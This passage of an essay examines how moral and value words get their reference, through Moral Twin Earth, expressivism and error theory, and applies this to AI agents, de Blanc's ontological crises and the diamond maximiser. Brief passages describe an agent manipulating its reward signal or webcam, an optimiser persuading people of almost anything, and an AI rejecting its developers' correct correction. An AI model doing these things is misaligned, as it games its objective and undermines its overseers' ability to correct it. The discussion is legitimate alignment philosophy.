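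On Boyd's theory, roughly, a term refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. The property then *causally regulates* the term. H2O regulates "water", for example, because people drank it, boiled it and eventually analysed it, and their beliefs about water improved as a result. Boyd suggests that a cluster of human goods regulates "good" in the same way. The cluster includes love, friendship, health, control over one's own life, physical recreation, and the enjoyment of ideas and art. He calls it homeostatic because its members tend to sustain one another. Friendship helps sick people recover, for example, and health makes it easier to see friends. His evidence that the cluster regulates "good" is that people have changed their minds about what is good as they have learned more about human needs.

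If harm is damage to this cluster, then the lonely man suffered harm when he lost touch with his sister and friends, however the staff would have labeled his case. On Boyd's theory, as on other externalist theories, people with very different views can talk about the same thing.

The comparison with water also answers an argument against identifying goodness with anything natural. G. E. Moore pointed out in 1903 that, whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, it still makes sense to ask whether the thing it describes is good. If goodness is being something we desire to desire, we can still ask whether what we desire to desire is good. But people could once have asked just as sensibly whether water was H2O, even though it is, because two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property.

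### Moral Twin Earth

In a series of papers beginning in 1991, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons tested Boyd's theory with a variant of Putnam's story. Moral Twin Earth is a distant planet much like ours, where people speak a language that sounds exactly like English. They use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions and institutions. They usually try to do what they call "right", feel guilty after doing what they call "wrong", and give these judgements special importance when deciding what to do. But a different property regulates their use of these words. Suppose that on Earth "right" responds to whether an action produces the most happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth it responds to whether an action avoids treating anyone as a mere means.

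A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Someone from Earth says that pushing him is right, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says that it isn't. On Boyd's theory, as Horgan and Timmons understand it, both could be speaking the truth, because different properties regulate their use of "right", so one is talking about happiness and the other about respect for persons. Their dispute would be like one between an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who look at a glass of H2O and argue over whether to call it "water". Those two would have nothing left to argue about once they learned that their words refer to different substances. But the two speakers in the trolley case still seem to disagree, even after they learn what regulates their words. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the meaning of "right" depends on its role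 in guiding action, not on the property that regulates its use.

They also use the story to revive Moore's argument. They argue that if we learn that H2O regulates our use of "water", we no longer wonder whether H2O is water, but we could learn that pleasure regulates our use of "good" and still wonder whether pleasure is good. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, objects to this way of putting it, because a theory of how words get their reference could be true without every competent speaker knowing it. But the theory would still have to explain why speakers react so differently to the two words.

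Some philosophers accept that the two people at the bridge refer to different properties and explain their disagreement in another way. David Copp and David Merli suggest that the two disagree about what to do. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell suggest that they are arguing about which concept to use, as people do when they argue about whether chess is a sport. Either suggestion would explain why the two seem to disagree, but each also allows that the Earthling's and the twin's claims about rightness are both true, whereas people who argue about the trolley usually think that at most one side is correct.

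The story may also be unfair to Boyd, because he does not count every causal connection as regulation. He requires that people be fairly good at finding out about the property and that their use of the word reflect this. Pekka Väyrynen argues that this condition may help Boyd, because people on the two planets presumably agree about most particular cases, and most of those shared judgements may be true. A single property might then explain both communities' success and be what both words refer to.

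In *Normative reference as a normative question*, Golub replies by describing a community whose moral judgements are much further from ours. Its moral code is about preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity, but its moral words guide action and criticism just as ours do. If our morality is even roughly correct, these people say few true things about wrongness, so their word for "wrong" does not meet Boyd's condition for referring to it. Boyd could insist that they are not talking about right and wrong at all, and Golub admits having little to say that would persuade anyone who accepts this to change their mind.

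### Kinds that matter to morality

Sayre-McCord keeps the causal part of Boyd's theory but denies that science determines which things are of the same kind. His answer to the qua problem is that "water" refers to H2O, and not to some other kind in the glass, because people use the word for whatever kind matters in natural science. Moral words, he argues, refer to whatever kinds matter in the best *moral* theory. Actions that have little in common scientifically might still belong to one moral kind.

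This would explain why we take people to have competing views about justice even when they respond to different natural features. Followers of John Rawls judge institutions by his two principles, utilitarians by whether they promote happiness, and egalitarians by how equally they distribute goods. According to Sayre-McCord, we treat these as competing views because we suppose that all three criteria arose in response to examples of the same moral kind. The people at the bridge can disagree for the same reason, if rightness regulates both their words and at least one of them is wrong about what rightness is.

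He also describes a community that we would interpret differently. Its members use "justice" to guide their actions, but they apply it only to whatever conforms to their existing social rules, and neither the rules nor what conforms to them is even approximately just. He thinks we should say they are talking about social approval rather than justice. We would still be in conflict with them about what should guide action, but a debate in which both sides used the word "justice" would be confused.

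One prediction is that hedonists, who believe that goodness is pleasure, will deny that the twins mean *good* by "good" if something other than pleasure regulates the word. Sayre-McCord sees some confirmation in the fact that people who resist this conclusion also tend to reject hedonism. This is his impression rather than a survey finding, and people could reject hedonism for many other reasons.

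His theory fits our reactions to these cases better than Boyd's does, but it is harder to apply. We would have to know which moral theory is best before we could find out what "right" refers to, much as Jackson and Pettit's account depends on what mature folk morality would contain. The theory gives engineers no neutral way to check whether a system's word refers to rightness. Golub also thinks it doesn't yet explain how we could disagree with the honour community, whose use of "wrong" responds so little to what is wrong.

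### Properties that are easier to refer to

David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others suggests another way the twins' words and ours could have the same referent. On the view philosophers now call *reference magnetism*, natural properties attract reference, so a word can refer to one even when people's use of the word fits something else slightly better. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson call these properties "elite", because "natural" already has a different meaning in ethics. They illustrate the idea with a simplified theory that scores each possible referent on how well it fits people's use of the word and on how elite it is. The word refers to whatever has the highest total score.

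With some invented scores, the two communities at the bridge might look like this:

| Candidate for "right" | Fit with our use | Fit with the twins' use | Eliteness | Our total | The twins' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the most happiness | 90 | 60 | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| Treating nobody as a mere means | 60 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| An elite property close to both | 80 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 120 |

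Both words refer to the elite property, although each community's use fits another property better. But if the elite property's eliteness were 15 instead of 40, its total would be 95 for both communities, and the words would again refer to different properties. The reply therefore works only if some elite property fits both communities' use fairly well, and if eliteness counts enough to outweigh the better fit of other properties.

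It also requires an account of what makes a moral property elite. For Lewis, the most elite properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less elite the longer their definitions in those terms. A definition of "maximises happiness" in terms of particles might be infinitely long, and so might definitions of rival properties. Laura and François Schroeter find it incredible that what we ought to do could depend on how many logical connectives such a definition needs. Dunaway and McPherson instead think we learn which properties are elite from respectable fields of inquiry, which may include moral theory. That is more plausible, but it brings their view close to Sayre-McCord's.

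Chalmers's *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* asks whether eliteness affects reference because speakers care about it or regardless of what they think. "Gold" refers to the element, not to gold-or-fool's-gold, and "plus" refers to addition, not quus. But informed speakers who think about these cases agree, so eliteness may matter only because it is part of what they already mean. If eliteness always determined reference, "weight" would probably refer to mass. Chalmers calls the view that eliteness matters only through speakers' own theories **weak** reference magnetism. On the **strong** view, eliteness has a role of its own. On the **ultra-strong** view, it can override speakers' informed and considered judgements, so "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. Chalmers finds the ultra-strong view clearly unattractive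 and sees little reason to accept even the strong one, except perhaps to break ties.

This is a serious problem for using magnetism against Moral Twin Earth. If both communities would agree about the bridge after enough information and reflection, magnetism is hardly needed to give their words a single referent. If they would still disagree, magnetism could do so only by overriding the considered judgements of at least one community, as it does in the Europe case. Weak magnetism avoids this, but it helps only if both communities already use "right" for whatever elite property underlies their examples.

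### Are intuitions about imagined planets evidence?

All these replies are meant to accommodate the feeling that the people at the bridge disagree. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that this is unnecessary because the feeling is no evidence about what moral words mean. She points out that Putnam asks people to use their own word and say whether XYZ is water, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask whether our word means the same as a word in a foreign language that nobody in the audience speaks. Someone can be fully competent with "right" without having any special ability to answer that question.

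Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn words. The average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, having learned roughly ten a day, many from a single encounter. Blind children learn at the same rate as sighted ones. A blind child may know water as the stuff with a certain taste and feel that comes in bathtubs and sippy cups. This way of identifying water would fail in many other places, but it lets the child talk to people about water, which Dowell considers enough for competence. Children also learn moral words early, and they would need a field linguist's skills to do so if competence with "wrong" included knowing when a foreign word means the same.

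Dowell also offers Cornell realists Ruth Millikan's theory, on which the feeling of disagreement would be misleading. Millikan treats words much as she treats the state in the frog's brain, so what a word refers to depends on what has kept people using it. If one property has kept "right" in use on Earth and another has done so on Moral Twin Earth, the two words differ in meaning, and speakers couldn't discover this by introspection. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that different properties regulate the words, so on this theory they would have stipulated that there is no disagreement.

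Dowell's argument considerably weakens the original Moral Twin Earth story, but it doesn't make the intuition about it worthless as evidence. Mark van Roojen replies that translators have to judge whether a foreign word means "wrong", and that such judgements can be evidence even though they don't come from competence with an English word. Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, agrees, but expects Dowell to answer that field linguists have this skill and philosophers don't. Hambly hopes that experimental philosophers will poll field linguists about Moral Twin Earth.

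### Cases with only one person

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* removes the foreign speakers from the story. An astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows that the astronaut could have come from either of two almost identical planets. Overall happiness regulates moral concepts on one planet, and treating people as ends in themselves regulates them on the other. The nurse asks about the man on the bridge, and the astronaut answers that pushing him would be wrong. Investigators then discover that the spaceship came from the happiness planet, so the crash must have scrambled the astronaut's moral judgement. Does this discovery settle whether pushing the man is right?

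Sinhababu thinks it plainly doesn't, although in the matching case about water it would. An astronaut who said that water was H2O, and then learned that XYZ regulated the word at home, would accept that water is XYZ. Likewise, if the astronaut remembered Ben as short, but a tall man turned out to regulate the name "Ben", the astronaut would accept that Ben is tall. But the astronaut can regard the home planet's moral history as a history of error, which makes little sense for its history of using "water".

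This avoids Dowell's main objection, since the astronaut judges an action and not a translation. Dowell could still reply that on Millikan's theory even our judgements about XYZ are not evidence. Sinhababu answers that Millikan's theory matches common intuition about XYZ, so it is hard to see why intuition should fail in such a similar case. But agreement in one case is only modest evidence that intuition is reliable. The difference between the two reactions is more persuasive. If a single theory is true of both words, its supporters need to explain why people readily give up their judgements about water but not about rightness.

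In another of Sinhababu's cases, sexism, racism and deference to the rich turn out to be the strongest influences, over the whole of history, on how people use "right". A causal theory then seems to imply that sexism, racism and deference to the rich are right. Boyd's condition that people's statements become truer over time does not obviously rule out this result, because in such a future their statements would become truer of the social hierarchy.

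In Hambly's version, Simon has unknowingly moved from Earth to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". He thinks that James, whom he met there, did what he ought to do, and he remembers that John, back on Earth, did what he ought to do. He concludes that each of them has done what he ought to do at least once. On a causal theory, "ought" changes its meaning between Simon's two premises, so his inference is as bad as concluding that a river bank and a savings bank are the same kind of bank. But the inference seems valid. Simon would notice that people around him apply "ought" differently, but people on Earth also differ in how they apply it, and we don't conclude that they have different concepts.

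These cases count heavily against the view that "right" refers to a natural property just because that property regulates how people use the word. They count much less against Sayre-McCord's view, because he never expected facts about this regulation to settle a moral question.

### Words that describe nothing

Perhaps "right" does not get its meaning by referring to a property. R. M. Hare argued in 1952 that people use moral words mainly to commend and guide, and that they can disagree because they share this evaluative meaning even when they apply the words to very different things. Modern views of this kind are called **expressivism**. They hold that to call an action wrong is to express an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan not to do it. On this view, the two people at the bridge disagree the way two people in the same car do when one plans to turn left and the other right. Expressivists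 can therefore accept the feeling that the two disagree without claiming that their words refer to the same thing.

The main difficulty for expressivism is that moral sentences work in arguments much as factual ones do. Someone may say, "If it is wrong to isolate a person, it is wrong to help a chatbot do it." The speaker has not disapproved of anything, but anyone who also accepts that isolating a person is wrong can conclude that helping a chatbot do it is wrong. This inference works only if "wrong" means the same thing in both statements, and that shared meaning does not seem to be disapproval. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have developed detailed answers, but philosophers still dispute whether they succeed.

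Golub combines expressivism with the view that moral properties are natural. On this view, a concept is the concept of wrongness because of its role in guiding action and criticism, so the honour community has it too. We use moral argument to work out which natural property wrongness is. The honour community can therefore be badly mistaken about wrongness while still talking about the same thing we are.

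**Error theory**, which J. L. Mackie defended in 1977, is the view that moral statements are meant to describe objective facts but that no such facts exist. "Wrong" would then refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" does. The view can also apply to one moral word at a time. Jeremy Bentham dismissed talk of rights as nonsense, and Sayre-McCord allows that he may have been right, since the best moral theory might not include rights. Error theory would have a limited effect on "harmful", because an error theorist can agree that the chatbot cut a man off from his family and left him unhappy, and deny only that this gave anyone an objective reason to stop it.

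### A trained AI in the place of the twins

Suppose the company replaces its screening system with an agent that uses "wrong" much as people do, to choose between actions, advise users and criticise its own past conduct. We tell it that the eight months of messages wronged the lonely man. It reads our arguments and answers that they did not. Each theory gives a different test of whether we have a disagreement:

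| Position | It disagrees with us if ... | It talks past us if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd | the same natural property regulates its word and ours | something else, such as raters' approval, regulates its word |
| Sayre-McCord | its use responds to what is wrong, however imperfectly | its use responds only to something of no moral importance |
| Reference magnetism | one elite property lies close enough to both uses | its use is too far from ours, or no nearby property is elite enough |
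| Expressivism | its judgement guides what it does and conflicts with ours | "wrong" plays no such role in it |
| Error theory | it also means to describe an objective fact | its word makes no such claim |

If error theory is right, nothing is morally wrong, so the agent's answer is literally true. Strangely, the same answer about murder would also be true.

On Boyd's theory, what an agent's moral words refer to depends largely on how it learned them. Learning from human text makes it more likely that they refer to what ours do, but later training on ratings could make them refer to raters' approval instead, just as the lawyers' labels could give "harmful" a new use. The agent's moral claims may then be true, but about raters' approval. More arguments about friendship and loneliness would be as useless to it as chemistry lessons about H2O would be to someone whose word "water" refers to XYZ.

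Sayre-McCord suggests a test that engineers could try. People who apply "gold" to everything that glitters may still be talking about gold, if they would change their criteria on learning more about the metal. Otherwise, they are probably talking about whatever glitters. We could likewise tell the agent that the man has stopped answering his sister's calls, and see whether such facts change its verdict when the raters' opinion stays the same. A change would be some evidence that its use of the word depends on more than approval, but the agent might just be predicting what better-informed raters would approve.

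Dowell's argument is a useful warning here. An agent that argues fluently about right and wrong will strongly seem to disagree with us, but on a theory like Millikan's, we can't tell from that impression whether it does. We would have to study what kept its moral words in use during training. An expressivist would look instead at whether its verdicts control its behaviour. On that view, a classifier whose output "wrong" goes into a log that nobody reads would not be making moral judgements, however accurate its labels.

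Boyd also thought that non-human linguists with no moral commitments could find out what "good" refers to by working out what best explains the achievements of moral discourse. His example was extraterrestrials, but an AI could in principle try the same. Golub doubts it would work, because the investigators would have to decide which social outcomes counted as achievements, which is already a moral judgement. If they adopted each community's own view of its achievements, "good" would refer to different things in communities with different values.

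Even a successful investigation might not tell an AI what is right. Hambly and Yeo set out the argument it would have to rely on:

1. "*x* is right" attributes to *x* whatever property regulates our use of "right" in the appropriate way.
2. Property *d* regulates our use of "right" in that way.
3. So "*x* is right" is true if and only if *x* has *d*.
4. So *x* is right if and only if *x* has *d*.

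The conclusion follows from the steps, but Hambly and Yeo argue that the steps can't justify it. People don't accept that a property matters morally until they have checked whether it does, for example by considering whether clearly right actions have it, and the argument skips this check. We would also trust the theory in step 1 partly because it fits moral judgements we already make, so it can't justify those judgements. Hambly and Yeo compare this to seeing striped animals at a zoo, taking them to be zebras, and concluding that they aren't painted mules. Seeing the stripes supports the belief that the animals are zebras only if we already have reason to think they aren't painted mules.

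The agent could be in the astronaut's position too. If we told it that raters' approval had regulated its use of the word "right", it could conclude that whatever raters approve is right, or that its training had sometimes misled it about what is right. Sinhababu's case supports the second reaction. That reaction would let an AI recognise a hundred bad labels as mistakes, but it would also let the AI reject a correction when its developers were right.

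### "Do the right thing"

In an exchange on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and other subjects, *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* considers an agent that understands language well and whose training has already removed any errors that a human wouldn't make. The proposition is that if someone tells this agent to do the right thing, its understanding of "right" will match what we would intuitively recognise as right.

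The page's main argument against the proposition is that "right" is a harder category to learn than "blue". A learner biased toward simple explanations will easily find the boundaries of natural categories. Human values depend on many details, and the boundaries of "right" seem simple to us only because we already have those values. Suppose eighteen things matter, but only seventeen of them differ between the good and bad examples in the data. Nothing in the data would lead the learner to include the eighteenth. For instance, if all the training conversations were short, the examples would not differ in how a year of conversation affects someone's friendships. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action will then tend to find extreme cases, where the missing consideration is most likely to matter.

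Working out what "right" refers to also requires philosophical thought, which may lead people, and perhaps an AI, to questions unlike any they have considered before. Defining "right" as whatever a model of a human would come to call right doesn't avoid this, because a strong optimiser could find arguments that persuade people of almost anything. The page does allow that an AI with a complete predictive model of a person might learn the boundaries of "right" from examples and by asking about unclear cases.

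A respondent on the same page calls these arguments weak. The respondent argues that nobody knows what it will take to train an AI out of its errors about language, so it is hard to justify high confidence that the method will leave out values. Learning a language doesn't have to consist of finding natural categories, and if values contain a lot of information, an AI may just need proportionately more data. An agent could also "do the right thing" by following an incomplete set of tentative views, some of them firm, such as a view against violating people's autonomy, rather than by scoring every outcome for rightness and choosing the highest. The respondent agrees, though, that many people are too optimistic about this working by default.

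The reply seems right that maximising a score is a poor interpretation of the instruction. A person asked to do the right thing usually avoids what is clearly wrong and asks about doubtful cases, and an agent that did the same would be less likely to go wrong because of the missing eighteenth consideration. The claim about data is less convincing, because more examples help only if the missing consideration varies in them. Another million short conversations would contain no information about the effects of a year of conversations.

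The theories of reference bear on whether the agent is mistaken, which is only part of this dispute. If the agent inherited "right" from human text, its word may refer to rightness even though it doesn't know about the eighteenth consideration, just as Putnam's "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't tell them from beeches. The agent would then be wrong by the standard of its own word, and we could correct it by argument. If its word instead refers to a property that involves only seventeen considerations, it would not be mistaken. In either case it would send the lonely man the same messages, unless it also treated its own verdicts as fallible and looked for what it might have missed.

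## What happens to a value concept when the AI replaces its picture of the world?

An AI that looks for considerations it has missed may discover that the basic kinds of thing in its model of the world, its ontology, don't exist, much as physicists discovered that there are no indivisible atoms. This is more disruptive than finding another consideration, because if the AI's goal is about those kinds of thing, it has to work out what the goal now requires.

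De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, stated the problem for an agent that maximises a utility function. The function assigns a number to each possible state of the world in the agent's old model, but not to any state in its new model, and the agent now considers only the new states possible. The agent can't rank its plans until something extends the function to these states. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, the goal no longer applies to anything in the model.

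An agent could avoid the problem if its goals concerned only its own sensory inputs, whose form stays the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for such changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

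### Four places become five

De Blanc describes an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth place has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

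To give the new places utilities, de Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *t*. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*)

A good map should let either model do the other's work. Suppose we take a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of a step, and translate that result back with a second map, ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and a state and its translation should lead the agent to expect the same sights. Let *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ be the tables of probabilities with which action *x* leads from one state to another in the two models, and let *A*₀ and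 *A*₁ be the tables of what the agent sees in each state. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ to minimise, in effect,

Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the states. It measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are identical.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs gave this map:

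| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new middle place has no old counterpart. It is two steps from each end, while old places 2 and 3 are each one step from one end and two from the other, so the map divides it almost equally between places 2 and 3. The goal is preserved because the new right end corresponds to the old one.

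Another goal would have translated less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in old place 3, the same map would give new place 4 a utility of 1 and the middle place 0.496. The agent would count standing in the middle as about half a success, although its old goal did not allow partial success. Predictions made by translating into the old model and back are also poor. They give a step right from the new middle place only about a 36% chance of leading to place 4, when in fact it always does. This does little harm, since the agent can predict with its new model and use φ only to value the outcomes.

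De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and the search for a map becomes impractical for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal.

Another weakness of the criterion is that it ignores what the goal is. Suppose a chatbot's old model has one state for "the man has someone to talk to", with a high utility, and its new model has separate states for talking to a friend and talking to a chatbot. If both new states resemble that old state more than any other, φ will give both a high utility, and the chatbot will still have no reason to send the lonely man back to his sister.

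Colthurst (2013) raises a related objection. In his example, an agent is on a line with positions 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. The agent then learns that the line really has positions 0 to 99. If each group of ten new positions corresponds to one old position, then 90 and 99 both have a utility of 9, and the agent has no reason to move from 90 to 99. Colthurst would prefer a utility that rises steadily along the line. A commenter replies that de Blanc's map gives probabilities, which can change smoothly from one position to the next. That is true, but the two models don't determine whether the probabilities should change smoothly.

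If an agent is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function doesn't determine how cautious it should be with the new one. Colthurst therefore thinks an agent needs *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which new utility function to adopt, such as a smooth or simple one. Programmers would have to supply these along with the original goal.

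### The diamond maximiser

The corridor agent has a complete list of states for both of its models. A more realistic agent would build its own models, in a form its programmers might not understand. The usual test case is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a precise definition (carbon atoms that each bond with four other carbon atoms), so the example avoids the difficulty of defining something as complicated as harm. The task is to write the machine's program, which may use unlimited computing power. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) also discusses this case.

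AIXI seems a natural starting point. It considers every program that could predict its sensory inputs from its actions, gives more weight to those that predict well, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. To turn it into a diamond maximiser, we would replace the reward with the amount of diamond in the world that each program describes.

But these programs can be anything that makes the right predictions. If the agent has a webcam, we know that a program's output represents what the webcam will record, but we don't know what the rest of the program represents. One program might model every atom in the room in a format nobody recognises. Another might simulate a universe whose inhabitants have an incentive to predict the webcam, so that diamonds in our world would appear only in their thoughts. No general rule finds the diamonds in both programs. Rewarding the agent when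 the webcam shows diamonds wouldn't help, because the agent could hold pictures of diamonds up to the webcam.

Suppose the programmers, who know about atoms but not about nuclei, restrict the agent to models they can read. Each model is a simulation of classical atoms in which a carbon atom has the code 6 and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The goal is to maximise the number of sixes that bond with exactly four other sixes. Then the agent sees results from nuclear physics experiments, but none of its permitted models contains a nucleus.

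The agent keeps working and looks for the simplest world of classical atoms that would produce what it has seen. That world contains an enormous computer, made of these atoms, which simulates nuclear physics and controls the webcam. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world *outside* this computer. Pärnpuu reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written much of the work on this problem, expects such an agent to treat the particles it observes as an illusion. It would behave as if it had only ever cared about diamonds made of indivisible carbon.

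The common-sense solution is **utility rebinding**, in which the agent concludes that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and counts those instead. When researchers described the problem, they had no formula that would make an agent do this. De Blanc's criterion needs a list of the states in each model, but rebinding would require programmers to recognise a pattern inside a model that didn't exist when they wrote the program. The agent would also need to switch between levels of description, such as wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and there was no established way to assign probabilities across such levels.

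An AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revises the laws of nature, so trouble need not start with new physics. The trouble also won't always be visible. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by Stuart Armstrong in which the least dangerous outcome is that the AI can no longer make sense of the world at all. The most dangerous is that a lot of noise enters its utility function, because people would have difficulty detecting the change.

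### Proposals for finding the diamonds again

One proposal is to restrict the agent to models in a readable language of objects, causes and categories, in the hope that the best model will contain a category for diamond. A theorem about translation between models gives conditions under which different models must share such categories. There are then two ways to search for the category, corresponding to the two families of theories of reference. A descriptivist would look for things that have six of one component and six of another and bond with four of their own kind in a tetrahedron, while an externalist would look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

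Either search could be repeated each time the model changes, but either might find several candidates. For example, the causes of a picture of a diamond include a jeweller and a camera as well as the diamond. The agent could ask its programmers which candidate they meant, but it would first have to identify the programmers in its new model. If its goals describe them as things made of indivisible atoms, and the new model has no such atoms, it will be unable to identify either the programmers or the diamonds.

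Another approach is to train an agent until it makes decisions based on whether they lead to more diamonds. In a comment on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a defender of this approach argues that such an agent would protect its goal, since it would reject a new utility function if adopting it led to no diamonds. The argument is good for an agent that still has a working concept of diamond, but it doesn't explain how the agent would recognise that a new utility function produces no diamonds when its new model of the world contains nothing labelled "diamond".

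An AI that contains a language model has an advantage here. To predict what people write, it has to model what they mean by "diamond", and it can keep that model whatever physics it adopts. It should easily work out that people who learn about nuclei still call the same stones diamonds. Where people's meaning is unclear, it could ask them, as in *concept extrapolation*, which has an AI form several extensions of a concept and check which one people intended. But a model of what people mean by "ghost" wouldn't enable an AI to make ghosts happy, because ghosts don't exist.

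### Did "carbon" always mean nuclei with six protons?

Suppose that in the programmers' theory, carbon is an indivisible particle that bonds with four others of its kind to form diamond. On a strict descriptivist theory, "carbon" then refers to nothing, just like "phlogiston", and the agent values a world full of diamonds no more than an empty one. Lewis's view gives a better result because it allows for theories that are slightly wrong. "Carbon" then refers to whatever comes closest to fitting the description, which is nuclei with six protons and their electrons. An externalist would say that the programmers inherited the word from people who had handled soot and diamonds, and that it referred to whatever those samples had in common. On this view, "carbon" always meant nuclei with six protons, and the programmers had a false belief about carbon.

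The looser descriptivism and externalism agree about carbon, but they can pick out different things in other cases, as they do with Gödel and Schmidt. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and believe that heat is a fluid called caloric. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. If we look for whatever best fits the theory of caloric, we may end up with electricity, which also flows from one body to another. If we look for what was causing people to feel warm, we find the motion of particles. An AI that always preserved the nearest fit to its old theory might fill the world with electric current instead of warmth.

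A descriptivist can reply that the description should include more than the theory of caloric, such as the fact that heat melts ice and makes hands feel warm. Particle motion fits that description best. So each theory's prediction depends on something the theory doesn't specify, either how much to put in the description or which part of the causal history to follow.

Philosophers have had the same argument about beliefs and desires, as Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009) recount in *Against Arguments from Reference*. Some philosophers expect neuroscience to show that our everyday theory of the mind is badly wrong. They assume that "belief" refers to whatever fits that theory, and conclude that there are no beliefs. William Lycan can accept the same neuroscience, but he assumes a causal theory of reference and concludes that beliefs exist and that we were mistaken about them.

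Mallon and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle such disputes by finding the correct theory of reference, because philosophers test these theories against intuitions, and intuitions vary. In an earlier experiment, they gave versions of the Gödel story to students in America and Hong Kong, and the Americans were more likely to share Kripke's judgement. The experiment tested only names, so it doesn't show that people would disagree about carbon. But the variation it found makes it risky to build one group's judgements about reference into an AI that will act for everybody.

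Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, find a gap in both sides' arguments. To get from "the word 'belief' refers to nothing" to "there are no beliefs", one has to assume that something is a belief just when "belief" refers to it. This principle can't be true on both theories of reference, though it sounds trivial, because they disagree about what the word refers to. Each side would have to show that its own theory makes the principle true, and neither has tried. Most of us reason in the opposite direction about carbon, rejecting strict descriptivism because it implies that there is no carbon, when we are sure that there is.

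Even once we know what a word refers to, we still have to decide what the agent should value. Arbital compares two possible future versions of a person who valued warmth and has just learned that heat is moving particles. One decides that only caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, was worth wanting, and stops caring about heat. The other values the moving particles instead. Both are consistent, and neither would want to become the other, so we can't choose between them by requiring consistency. Arbital recommends that when something valuable turns out to consist of smaller parts, we should by default value the parts as we valued the whole. It presents this as a claim about what we *should* do, not as a discovery about heat or the word "heat".

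### Do animals have souls?

That default works only if the valuable thing turned out to consist of something. An eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask whether animals have souls. If a modern friend answers "no, nothing does," the altruist may conclude that animals don't matter. By the same reasoning people wouldn't matter either, which is surely not what the altruist was asking about.

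If "soul" refers only to something that fits a strict description, which might include immortality, then it has no referent. If it refers to whatever fits the description best, the referent depends on which part of the description counts most. Most animals lack a soul if it is above all what reasons and speaks, but many have one if it is above all what feels pain.

Externalism doesn't help much more, because nobody ever pointed to a sample of soul the way people pointed to lumps of coal. As Schloeder notes in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, causal theorists accept that a term fails to refer if the original samples share no suitable inner nature. Even if talk of souls responded to something real, such as the difference between a living body and a corpse, taking "soul" to refer to life would mean that oysters and oak trees have souls, which brings the altruist no closer to a decision about meat.

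Pärnpuu calls goals of this kind *warrantless* and compares them to an instruction to find the sister of someone who has no sister. The altruist has more guidance, since the concern for animals may not have started with a theory of souls. Arbital discusses people who believe that goodness is whatever God wants and then lose their faith. They could despair, look for the nearest thing to God, or return to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory and apply them to the world as they now see it. The altruist could similarly return to feeling sorry for a beaten horse.

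Retracing one's steps could also mean losing good values. Arbital points out that the belief that God created all souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. An AI that discarded every value with a false theory in its past might discard that opposition too. And we may be in the altruist's position ourselves. If asked what matters about animals, many of us would mention suffering, and would explain suffering by the felt quality of experience, which nobody has yet explained in terms of anything else.

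### Carbon-14 and lead

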